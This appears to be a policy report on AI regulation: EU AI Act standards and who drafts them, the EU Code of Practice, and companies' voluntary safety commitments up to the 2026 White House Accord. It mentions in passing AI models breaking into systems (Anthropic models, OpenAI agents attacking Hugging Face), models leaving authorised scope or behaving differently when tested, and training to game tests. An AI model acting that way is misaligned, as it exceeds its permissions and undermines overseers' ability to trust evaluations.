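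The EU also gave companies more time. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the new dates under the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026. Duties for high-risk uses such as employment and law enforcement moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending law's recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), list "the delayed preparation of standards" and governments' delays in setting up supervision and conformity checks among the reasons for the heavier burden on companies.

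Private committees thus helped to delay a public law by a year or more. This is a problem even if nobody stalled on purpose, since a company that wanted its duties to start later had little reason to hurry. Legislators had alternatives. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies miss their deadline, and the EU could have kept the original dates and let companies prove compliance without standards.

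By mid-October 2026, only one of the requested standards had become a harmonised standard.

| Standard | Part of the AI Act it supports | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management, EN 18286 | Article 17 | Adopted in July 2026 and cited on 14 October |
| Risk management, prEN 18228 | Article 9 | Still a working draft in October 2025; not cited by mid-October 2026 |
| Trustworthiness framework | Articles 12 to 15, on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | In development in September 2025; not cited by mid-October 2026 |
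| Datasets and bias | Article 10 | In development in September 2025; not cited by mid-October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15 | In development in September 2025; not cited by mid-October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment framework | Article 43 | In development in September 2025; not cited by mid-October 2026 |

The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker. The draft went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025 and reached the Official Journal almost a year later. A vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so the first standard apparently didn't take the shortcut.

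### From Article 17 to a clause

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures for making sure their products comply with the law. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 turns the article's main duties into clauses that a company can follow and an auditor can check.

| Duty under Article 17 | Clause in the draft |
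|---|---|
| Have a strategy for complying with the law | 4.4 |
| Make managers and staff accountable | 5.3 |
| Test and validate the system | 8.4 |
| Manage data | 8.5 |
| Monitor the system after sale | 9.4 |
| Report serious incidents | 9.5 |

Clause 4.4 of the draft requires the provider to write down a strategy that covers the quality system itself, data management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The strategy must also cover the Act's seven groups of essential requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity. For each requirement that applies, the provider can choose to comply through a harmonised standard, the Commission's common specifications, another standard or a technical solution of its own. The draft gives the example of a company that sells AI-enabled fall detectors and develops its own solution after a thorough risk assessment.

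An auditor can check whether the fall detector company has a written strategy and has chosen a way to meet each requirement. But clause 4.4 sets no limit on how many falls the detector may miss. The company has to find or justify that figure elsewhere.

The legal benefit of EN 18286 may also be smaller than its status suggests. The European Commission's revised request for the standards described the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system itself, whereas quality management comes under Article 17. On that wording, following EN 18286 would be good evidence that a company meets Article 17, but would not create a formal presumption that its product is accurate, secure or under proper human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything", which overstates the effect of a management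 standard that depends on several unfinished standards.

### Processes and measured outcomes

EN 18286 is mainly a process standard, which specifies how an organisation should manage its work. An outcome standard sets a result that a product must achieve. For example, European toy standards prohibit toys for children under three from having parts that fit inside a small test cylinder. The Chinese chatbot standard mentioned earlier also sets an outcome, a minimum refusal rate.

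Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. A process standard might require the company to look for bias, record the results, assign someone to fix any problems and check again after release. An outcome standard might require the software to recommend equally qualified men and women at rates no more than two percentage points apart. A careless company could follow the process standard and still sell biased software, but that software would fail the outcome standard if the test measured bias accurately.

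Process standards suit a wide range of systems and go out of date more slowly, so a committee can agree on them more easily. They also let the committee avoid choosing the two-point limit, a partly political decision of the kind Hadfield and Clark don't want industry committees to make. A legislature or regulator could set the limit and ask the committee only for a reliable way to measure compliance.

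Under an outcome standard, a developer may train a model to do well on the published test without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Tests for frontier models are also hard to design. A standard might allow an agent to leave its authorised scope no more than once in 10,000 simulated tasks, but the simulations might not resemble real work, and a model might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Until better tests exist, a process standard can at least require developers to look for dangerous behaviour and keep records that others can examine.

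### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known international process standard for AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to handle the risks of its AI. Outside certification bodies, not ISO, examine organisations and issue certificates, which usually last three years, with an inspection each year.

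A certificate shows that auditors found the organisation's management system met the standard within a stated scope. The organisation should have an AI policy, people responsible for it, a way of assessing risks and their effects on others, and a procedure for correcting mistakes. This helps customers judge a supplier, particularly a small one without a public record. But the scope may cover only one product or department, so a customer should read it before relying on the certificate.

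An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that a particular model is safe, accurate or unbiased, or that it has passed any specific test. The organisation largely decides how much risk to accept and which of the standard's listed controls apply, though it must justify leaving any out. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) describes the standard as helping an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives". In the draft of EN 18286, by contrast, quality means compliance with the law. This difference helps explain why JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, even though ISO/IEC 42001 has also become a European one. A European standard creates a presumption of conformity only if the Commission has cited it for that purpose.

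Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The break-ins by its models in 2026 don't prove that the certificate was undeserved, because a company can have a sound management system and still make a serious mistake. An auditor could use the standard to check whether Anthropic investigated the mistake and corrected its procedures. Somebody would have to test a new model to find out whether it would do the same thing.

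## Who drafts AI standards and what their presence changes

A committee that wants to specify how to test an AI system needs people who have tested one, and many of those people work for companies that will have to follow the standard. Standards bodies consider this a strength. ISO describes standards as "the distilled wisdom of people with expertise in their subject matter" and says it responds to market needs. Companies have test data and engineering experience, and they pay their experts' salaries while they draft. They also have to apply the finished standard, so their engineers are likely to notice a requirement that nobody can measure.

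The European Commission made much the same argument in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. It said that private companies can reasonably take an active part because turning legal requirements into technical ones takes specialists, and because companies are the main users of the resulting standards.

This is a good reason to ask companies how to measure bias, but not to let them decide how much bias is acceptable. Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. Under the AI Act they also have to protect fundamental rights. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a French doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with JTC 21 experts, Gornet (2025) argues that this leaves many value judgements to the standards.

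### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the people who write the AI Act's standards. The best-known figures come from *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who said they belonged to JTC 21 or whose colleagues described them as members, and by adding a few names from speaker biographies and similar pages.

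| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had a single representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

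The researchers found at most 72% of the experts, because the Commission put the total at more than 200, and the researchers could not confirm every membership. They saw no reason to think that some groups advertise their membership more than others. That seems optimistic, because a consultant can win clients by mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn, while a civil servant gains little. The count also gives the same weight to someone who drafts clauses every week and someone who rarely attends.

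The Commission's account has shifted. In January 2025 it acknowledged to the campaigners that industry still made up the majority. In March 2025 a JTC 21 group on inclusiveness surveyed the experts. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission gave no response rate.

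The two counts may not conflict. People from outside industry make up 45% of the total if the 24 consultants on the campaigners' list count as industry, and 62% if they count as independents. Whether industry has a majority therefore depends largely on whom the consultants work for, and they don't have to declare that publicly.

Civil society groups take part in drafting AI standards. The European Commission (2025) named the consumer body ANEC, the trade union confederation ETUC, the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, and said that far more such groups were involved than in other product safety work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, runs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

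The national committees that decide how each country votes are more lopsided. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry had more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society had 4% of the French seats and two of the 89 British ones. The Dutch committee had more members from branches of the electronics company Philips than from civil society.

### The cost of taking part

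Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, but their time costs far more. Spending one day a week on a single standard, 45 weeks a year for three years, would cost €81,000 at €600 a day. Following all six standards listed in the previous section would cost €162,000 a year. ETUC's average EU grant for standards work is €366,000 a year, and it has to cover every field from machinery to AI.

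The EU gives an average of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. A Commission evaluation found that the money covers most of their costs, but that they still struggle with long procedures and international work.

Large companies can divide the work. Gornet found that their experts tend to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society are often frustrated by a lack of time and money. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, described similar barriers in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023). In *European AI Standards* (2025), Robert Kilian, Linda Jäck and Dominik Ebel describe the problem for small AI companies, which can rarely spare anyone for a committee but must still comply with the standards it produces.

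Experience matters too. One person from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents, while other members had worked on standards for 20 years. An officer on a national AI committee estimated that about 20 people follow the work closely and no more than five write the standards. If that is typical, a company with one diligent drafter may have more influence than ten organisations that only send comments.

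### First drafts and national seats

Working groups often begin by inviting contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, says companies with an internal AI policy can submit it as a starting point. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. Critics who join later have to persuade the group to depart from a text it has already discussed.

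A company with offices in several countries can also join several national committees. It gets no vote of its own, but its employees can raise the same point on behalf of different countries. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, saw an expert defend a comment by someone from another country who worked for the same company.

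Having experts from several countries helps a company most in the working groups, where experts speak for themselves and the convenor judges whether they agree. Suppose 20 experts from 20 countries discuss whether to make a bias test compulsory, and ten object. If six of the ten work for one company or its consultants, at most five independent organisations object, but the convenor sees opposition from half the countries.

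Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed on, so Microsoft didn't control those countries' votes. But the head still has a say in how the committee reaches its position and when to raise a question. Microsoft also hosted a JTC 21 plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. Paying for a meeting is unlikely to get a clause changed, but it does little to reassure outsiders.

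### Text imported from ISO

Many European standards start as international ones. At the end of 2023, CEN had adopted 35% of its standards directly from ISO, and 81% of CENELEC's came from the IEC. In JTC 21's progress chart from autumn 2024, more than a third of the standards in development closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven of those international texts, and six of the seven worked for companies.

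A JTC 21 member who wants to change such a text therefore joins a discussion that began elsewhere. The European consumer, labour and environmental groups have no automatic right to attend ISO meetings, and attending would roughly double the resources they need. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the ISO/IEC committee on AI at the time of the investigation.

International standards often contain recommendations, which cost companies less than requirements do. Recommendations are of little use under the AI Act, because a company can't show that it meets the law by following optional advice. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that many participants preferred best-practice standards to enforceable requirements.

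Reusing international standards can let a company that sells in Germany and Japan follow one standard instead of two, and it can save time for a committee that is already late. The risk is that Europe also adopts choices made without European law in mind.

### What changed in the text

Attendance figures and accounts of tactics show that companies had many opportunities to influence the standards. To show that the companies succeeded, a researcher would have to compare successive drafts, identify who proposed each change and find out why the group accepted it. Outsiders can't normally do this for JTC 21, because the drafts and minutes circulate inside the committee. Even the official comment tables usually identify the national body that submitted each comment, not the company whose employee wrote it.

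The best-documented dispute concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard described in the previous section. An expert who sat on both the European and international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the big American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for the European standard.

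The main obstacle was the meaning of "risk". ISO/IEC 42001 covers risks to an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert warned that ISO's definition would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against profit. The experts eventually agreed to go through the international standard line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and replacing the rest. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17.

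JTC 21 wrote EN 18286. The standard's legal status may benefit companies more than the Commission's request for the standards suggested. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox says in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that companies following EN 18286 will be presumed to conform with Article 17.

If the expert's account is right, the large companies did not get the text they wanted. They may have lost because other participants argued well, but the Commission's power to refuse a citation probably mattered at least as much. Companies had little to gain from winning the argument in the committee if the resulting standard had no legal effect.

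The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Some people it interviewed suspected that the large companies wanted the delay because they preferred to keep the work at ISO. That is possible, but a dispute over whether a standard fits the law would take time even if everyone acted in good faith.

Vague standards are also ambiguous evidence of company influence. A company might push for vague wording to make compliance easier, but Gornet offers another explanation, that standards bodies use general language to avoid hard choices about values. Removing every company from JTC 21 would not make it easier to agree on how much bias is acceptable. Gornet warned in 2025 that the planned trustworthiness framework might largely repeat existing ethical and legal principles. She proposes writing standards for particular uses, such as recruitment software,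 where a committee could be more precise.

Civil society's claims need the same caution. Its members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights, but outsiders can't check which clauses they changed either.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the secrecy to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, require consultants to name their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests. The complaint concerned the Commission because the Ombudsman oversees EU institutions and has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC.

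Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. Her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contains 13 questions to the Commission and a list of documents she wanted to inspect. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. She found this hard to reconcile with the *James Elliott* ruling, under which the Commission must monitor the work closely.

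In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but don't draft or vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found several problems, including technical requirements that weren't detailed enough. The Commission also decided to do the final assessment itself instead of relying on outside consultants.

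It refused to open up the process, however, and gave three main reasons:

- A draft is not yet EU law. The 2024 court ruling on public access to standards therefore doesn't apply until the Commission cites the finished text.
- Publishing the preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially, since they earn money from their standards.
- Members of the Commission's own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applied to JTC 21, this rule would exclude AI developers and their expertise.

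The third reason is a good argument against banning people with an interest, but it doesn't explain why they can't disclose that interest. JTC 21 could keep every company engineer and publish the name of each one's employer. The second reason applies better to draft text than to a list of affiliations, because customers don't buy such lists. As for the first reason, the public can do more with a draft before it becomes law than afterwards.

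The Commission also said that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Five officials from its AI unit can log in to JTC 21's online folders, but the folders list only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission must therefore monitor the committee without having an official record of who pays its members. In its request for the standards, it did require a report every six months on how CEN and CENELEC had involved small firms and civil society.

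The secrecy is less complete than the campaigners suggest. They quote a code of conduct that stops participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation, but the full rule covers information that is not in the official minutes and allows disclosure with consent. CEN and CENELEC point to the committee's website and a newsletter on inclusiveness, and say they have done more than usual to inform the public.

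On 30 April 2026 Anjinho welcomed the Commission's detailed answers but wrote that important questions about transparency remained. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* records that she asked for talks about what legal powers the Commission had to make the standards bodies more open. She noted that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and participant lists.

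The European Ombudsman announced the outcome on 27 November. Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work more transparently. Two years after the campaigners began asking, the Commission had answered a forum's questions in public, which is a gain in accountability. But the experts' affiliations could still stay secret, because the Ombudsman can't order anyone to publish them. By then EN 18286 was already in force as a harmonised standard.

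### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The AI Act relies on a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, including frontier models, until harmonised standards exist. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, and independent experts wrote the text.

The AI Office invited model developers and national authorities to take part, and gave civil society, academics and others a supporting role. It received 430 submissions at the start, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest. The chairs and vice-chairs included computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and AI researcher Nuria Oliver. Unlike JTC 21's experts, they signed their work publicly, and published three drafts before the final version.

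The developers also met with the chairs in workshops that other participants did not attend. Companies may speak more freely about unreleased models and security weaknesses when their critics and competitors are absent. But nobody else could contradict a developer who exaggerated the cost of a test. Publishing a summary of each company's requests would have reduced this problem without exposing trade secrets.

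Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in January 2025 that the developers would do most of the drafting. In the end the chairs kept control of it, although the developers had better access to the chairs than anyone else did.

### Three provisions from draft to draft

Because the chairs published their drafts, outsiders can follow a provision from one version to the next.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
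|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Independent experts assess risks throughout a model's life, where appropriate | Outside assessment of systemic risks before release, with exceptions | Outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions |
| Large-scale discrimination | On the main list of systemic risks | On a list of further risks to consider | Not among the four risks every signatory must assess, but companies must consider fundamental rights when looking for others |
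| Copyright in data from third parties | Check the supplier's compliance before signing a contract | Make reasonable efforts to find out how the supplier collected the data | No separate measure |

CCIA Europe, a trade group for large technology companies, complained that the third draft's provisions on outside assessment were still too burdensome. Many safety researchers wanted outside assessment to be compulsory. The final code kept it but limited it to the model rather than the developer's whole assessment of the model's risks. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched in good time and found no qualified evaluator.

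The change in how discrimination risks were treated provoked more protest. Digital rights groups objected, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission that making such risks optional was undemocratic. They won a partial concession. The four compulsory risks are still help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but companies must now consider risks to fundamental rights when deciding what else to assess.

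Authors and publishers wanted developers to check where purchased data came from, while technology companies argued that the code's copyright rules went beyond the law. The final code still commits signatories to respecting website owners' opt-outs when they collect data themselves, but it no longer specifically requires those who buy a dataset to ask how the seller obtained it.

All three provisions ended up closer to what companies had asked for. This is better evidence of influence than a list of participants, but it doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes. The AI Act doesn't require every developer to hire outside testers, and its definition of systemic risk refers to a model's most advanced capabilities, which fits a cyberattack more easily than biased hiring. The chairs therefore had legal reasons to narrow the text, regardless of lobbying. They published no draft between March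 and July, so outsiders can't see how the last changes came about.

The final code still contains substantive requirements for companies. A developer must tell the AI Office within five days if it learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, while California currently allows 15 days for most critical incidents.

### Who signed and what the code does now

By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

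Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act applies either way. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies. Meta, which did not sign, has to show this by other means, and the Commission has warned that companies outside the code may face more requests for information. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code creates no presumption of conformity.

The code has mattered more since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and the Act requires it to take their voluntary commitments into account when it sets a fine. Any gap in the code therefore also weakens enforcement, at least for the companies that signed.

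The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that Anjinho opened a separate inquiry into possible differences between the AI Act and the code, including on energy. The Act requires developers to document a model's energy use, or an estimate of it. She closed her inquiry on energy use on 8 October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims for such data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). The Commission doesn't have to wait for a new code, because it can already ask developers for the required documentation.

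## Whether AI companies keep voluntary commitments

A company that signs the EU code of practice still answers to a regulator that can fine it. Most of the promises AI companies have made to governments since 2023 are not enforced by any such law, so they show what self-regulation achieves by itself. For self-regulation to work, companies have to keep their promises and outsiders have to be able to check whether they did.

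### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, research AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

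The wording of the commitments left gaps. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company could release a slightly weaker model without the commitments applying to it. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best one.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point on a question if its own published documents showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team then settled the 117 on which the two had disagreed.

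| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53%. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored much higher than those that signed in September. The July signers had only two extra months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that their practices fitted the commitments better to begin with.

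The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because half of them didn't make audio or image models and mostly got the points anyway. The eight that made them averaged 84%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored nothing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let a federal institute test their models.

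### Reading the scores

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. But for every question about weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more without making theft easier.

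A high score doesn't prove that a company kept its promises either. Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own documents and ignored leaks and press reports, so a false statement could earn a point. They also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

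The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would presumably have done anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise.

Even a precise promise can be hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI separately promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on research into controlling superintelligence, over four years. In May 2024, just after OpenAI dissolved the research team, *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything close to that share. Only insiders could see how the company divided its computing power. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research,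 which was fair by their criteria because the commitment to the White House mentioned no amount.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A few more companies joined later. Each framework would explain how the company measures severe risks, what level of risk it considers intolerable and what it will do to stay below that level.

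Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. Two smaller developers, Magic and Naver, followed that summer. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs around the time of the Paris summit, and Nvidia also produced one. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, in which it said it would finish the framework within three months, but it took six. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among the companies that had published nothing by the deadline.

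Several companies published frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, which is decent evidence that the promise had an effect. They had promised a document by a set date, and anyone could check whether it existed, so a missed deadline would be easy to notice.

The companies' safety frameworks were weak. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have reached only 52%. Most frameworks gave no numerical limit on acceptable risk and didn't specify which capabilities would make the company pause development. The scores cover only the text of the frameworks as of 2025, so they don't measure whether the companies followed them.

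The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, also assesses what AI companies do in practice, and in December 2025 it gave none of them a grade above C+.

In the Seoul commitments, companies also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google said it was keeping them. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing such a document, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

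### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

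Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The capability thresholds had also proved unclear, because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. And the company thought it could not reach the highest levels of security without help from governments. It replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

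The first reason is the problem shown in the two-company example, and it supports a law that binds every company. It also makes a company's promise to pause least reliable when rivals are close behind, as they usually are at the frontier.

Critics answered that a fixed commitment is valuable because it binds a company even when keeping it is inconvenient. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without clear tripwires, danger could build up gradually and never trigger an alarm. The revision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic and other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Those commitments made no exception for a company with a narrow lead. But each company sets its own thresholds, so Anthropic could argue that it still complies.

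Suppose in 2027 Anthropic trains a model that it can't adequately secure, while a rival is one month behind. Its 2023 policy would have required it to stop, but its 2026 policy allows it to continue. An auditor who compares its conduct with the policy in force would find nothing wrong in either case. This kind of audit tests whether a company follows its rules, but not whether it has weakened them since announcing them. Auditors could also compare each new version of the policy with the last and report every requirement the company has weakened.

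California law has the same gap. Since January 2026, SB 53 has allowed the state to fine a large developer that doesn't follow the current version of its own safety framework. The developer can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic still delayed a training run in November 2026, but such decisions now depend much more on its executives' judgement.

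### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the White House that day but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had made the 2023 commitments.

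The Accord is 308 words long. Its full text, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, describes four layers of checks:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
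2. **An internal team.** It makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord makes a promise, though not a precise one. It says that each company "should implement" the four layers, and near the end the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But it doesn't define "robust" controls or say which models count as frontier models. Critics have focused instead on the word "should", which AI Central writes that the document uses throughout.

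The Accord sets no penalties for companies that break it and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to the *National Law Review*. Companies don't have to publish their audits, so the public may have to take their word for the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and, in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, said that the companies "understand that they have to self-police".

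Mowshowitz still considers the Accord real progress. He expects the companies to follow it because the steps are basic and obviously worthwhile. He thinks its most important line is the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord doesn't change antitrust law, but the government is unlikely to sue the companies for meeting, since the president took part in the signing ceremony. That could help the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

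He is less sure about the board committees. OpenAI already had one when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and he thinks the committee either wasn't told what it needed to know or failed to act.

After studying the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones be precise, suited to each company's business and open to public checks. The Accord as signed largely did not follow this advice. It contained no deadlines, and its terms were the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for OpenAI.

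### The deadlines of December and January

The deadlines the companies accepted on 3 December make the Accord a little more precise. The table pairs the White House statement, as quoted by CNA, with what an outsider could check.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
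| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if someone publishes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place | The standards, if the companies publish them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the company says the committee met |

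None of these deadlines had passed in early December, so there was little to check beyond whether the companies had accepted them. The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", but nobody had fully defined those areas by 3 December, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Semafor's coverage. A company could therefore hire an auditor before knowing exactly what the auditor would examine.

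The dates cast doubt on AI Central's claim that every signatory already had all four layers in place, since companies that did would hardly have needed until the end of December to form a team and hire an auditor. AP reported more cautiously that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had previously promised to.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that represents the government in these meetings, on 4 October, and it is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline. It would be an obvious place to list which companies had met their deadlines.

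### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and AI companies together for another declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, reports that six governments signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It reports that ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI. Other reports mention seven companies, but they are counting those that took part in the meeting, and a company could have signed without attending.

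The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, as did the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, whose countries aren't on BetaKit's list.

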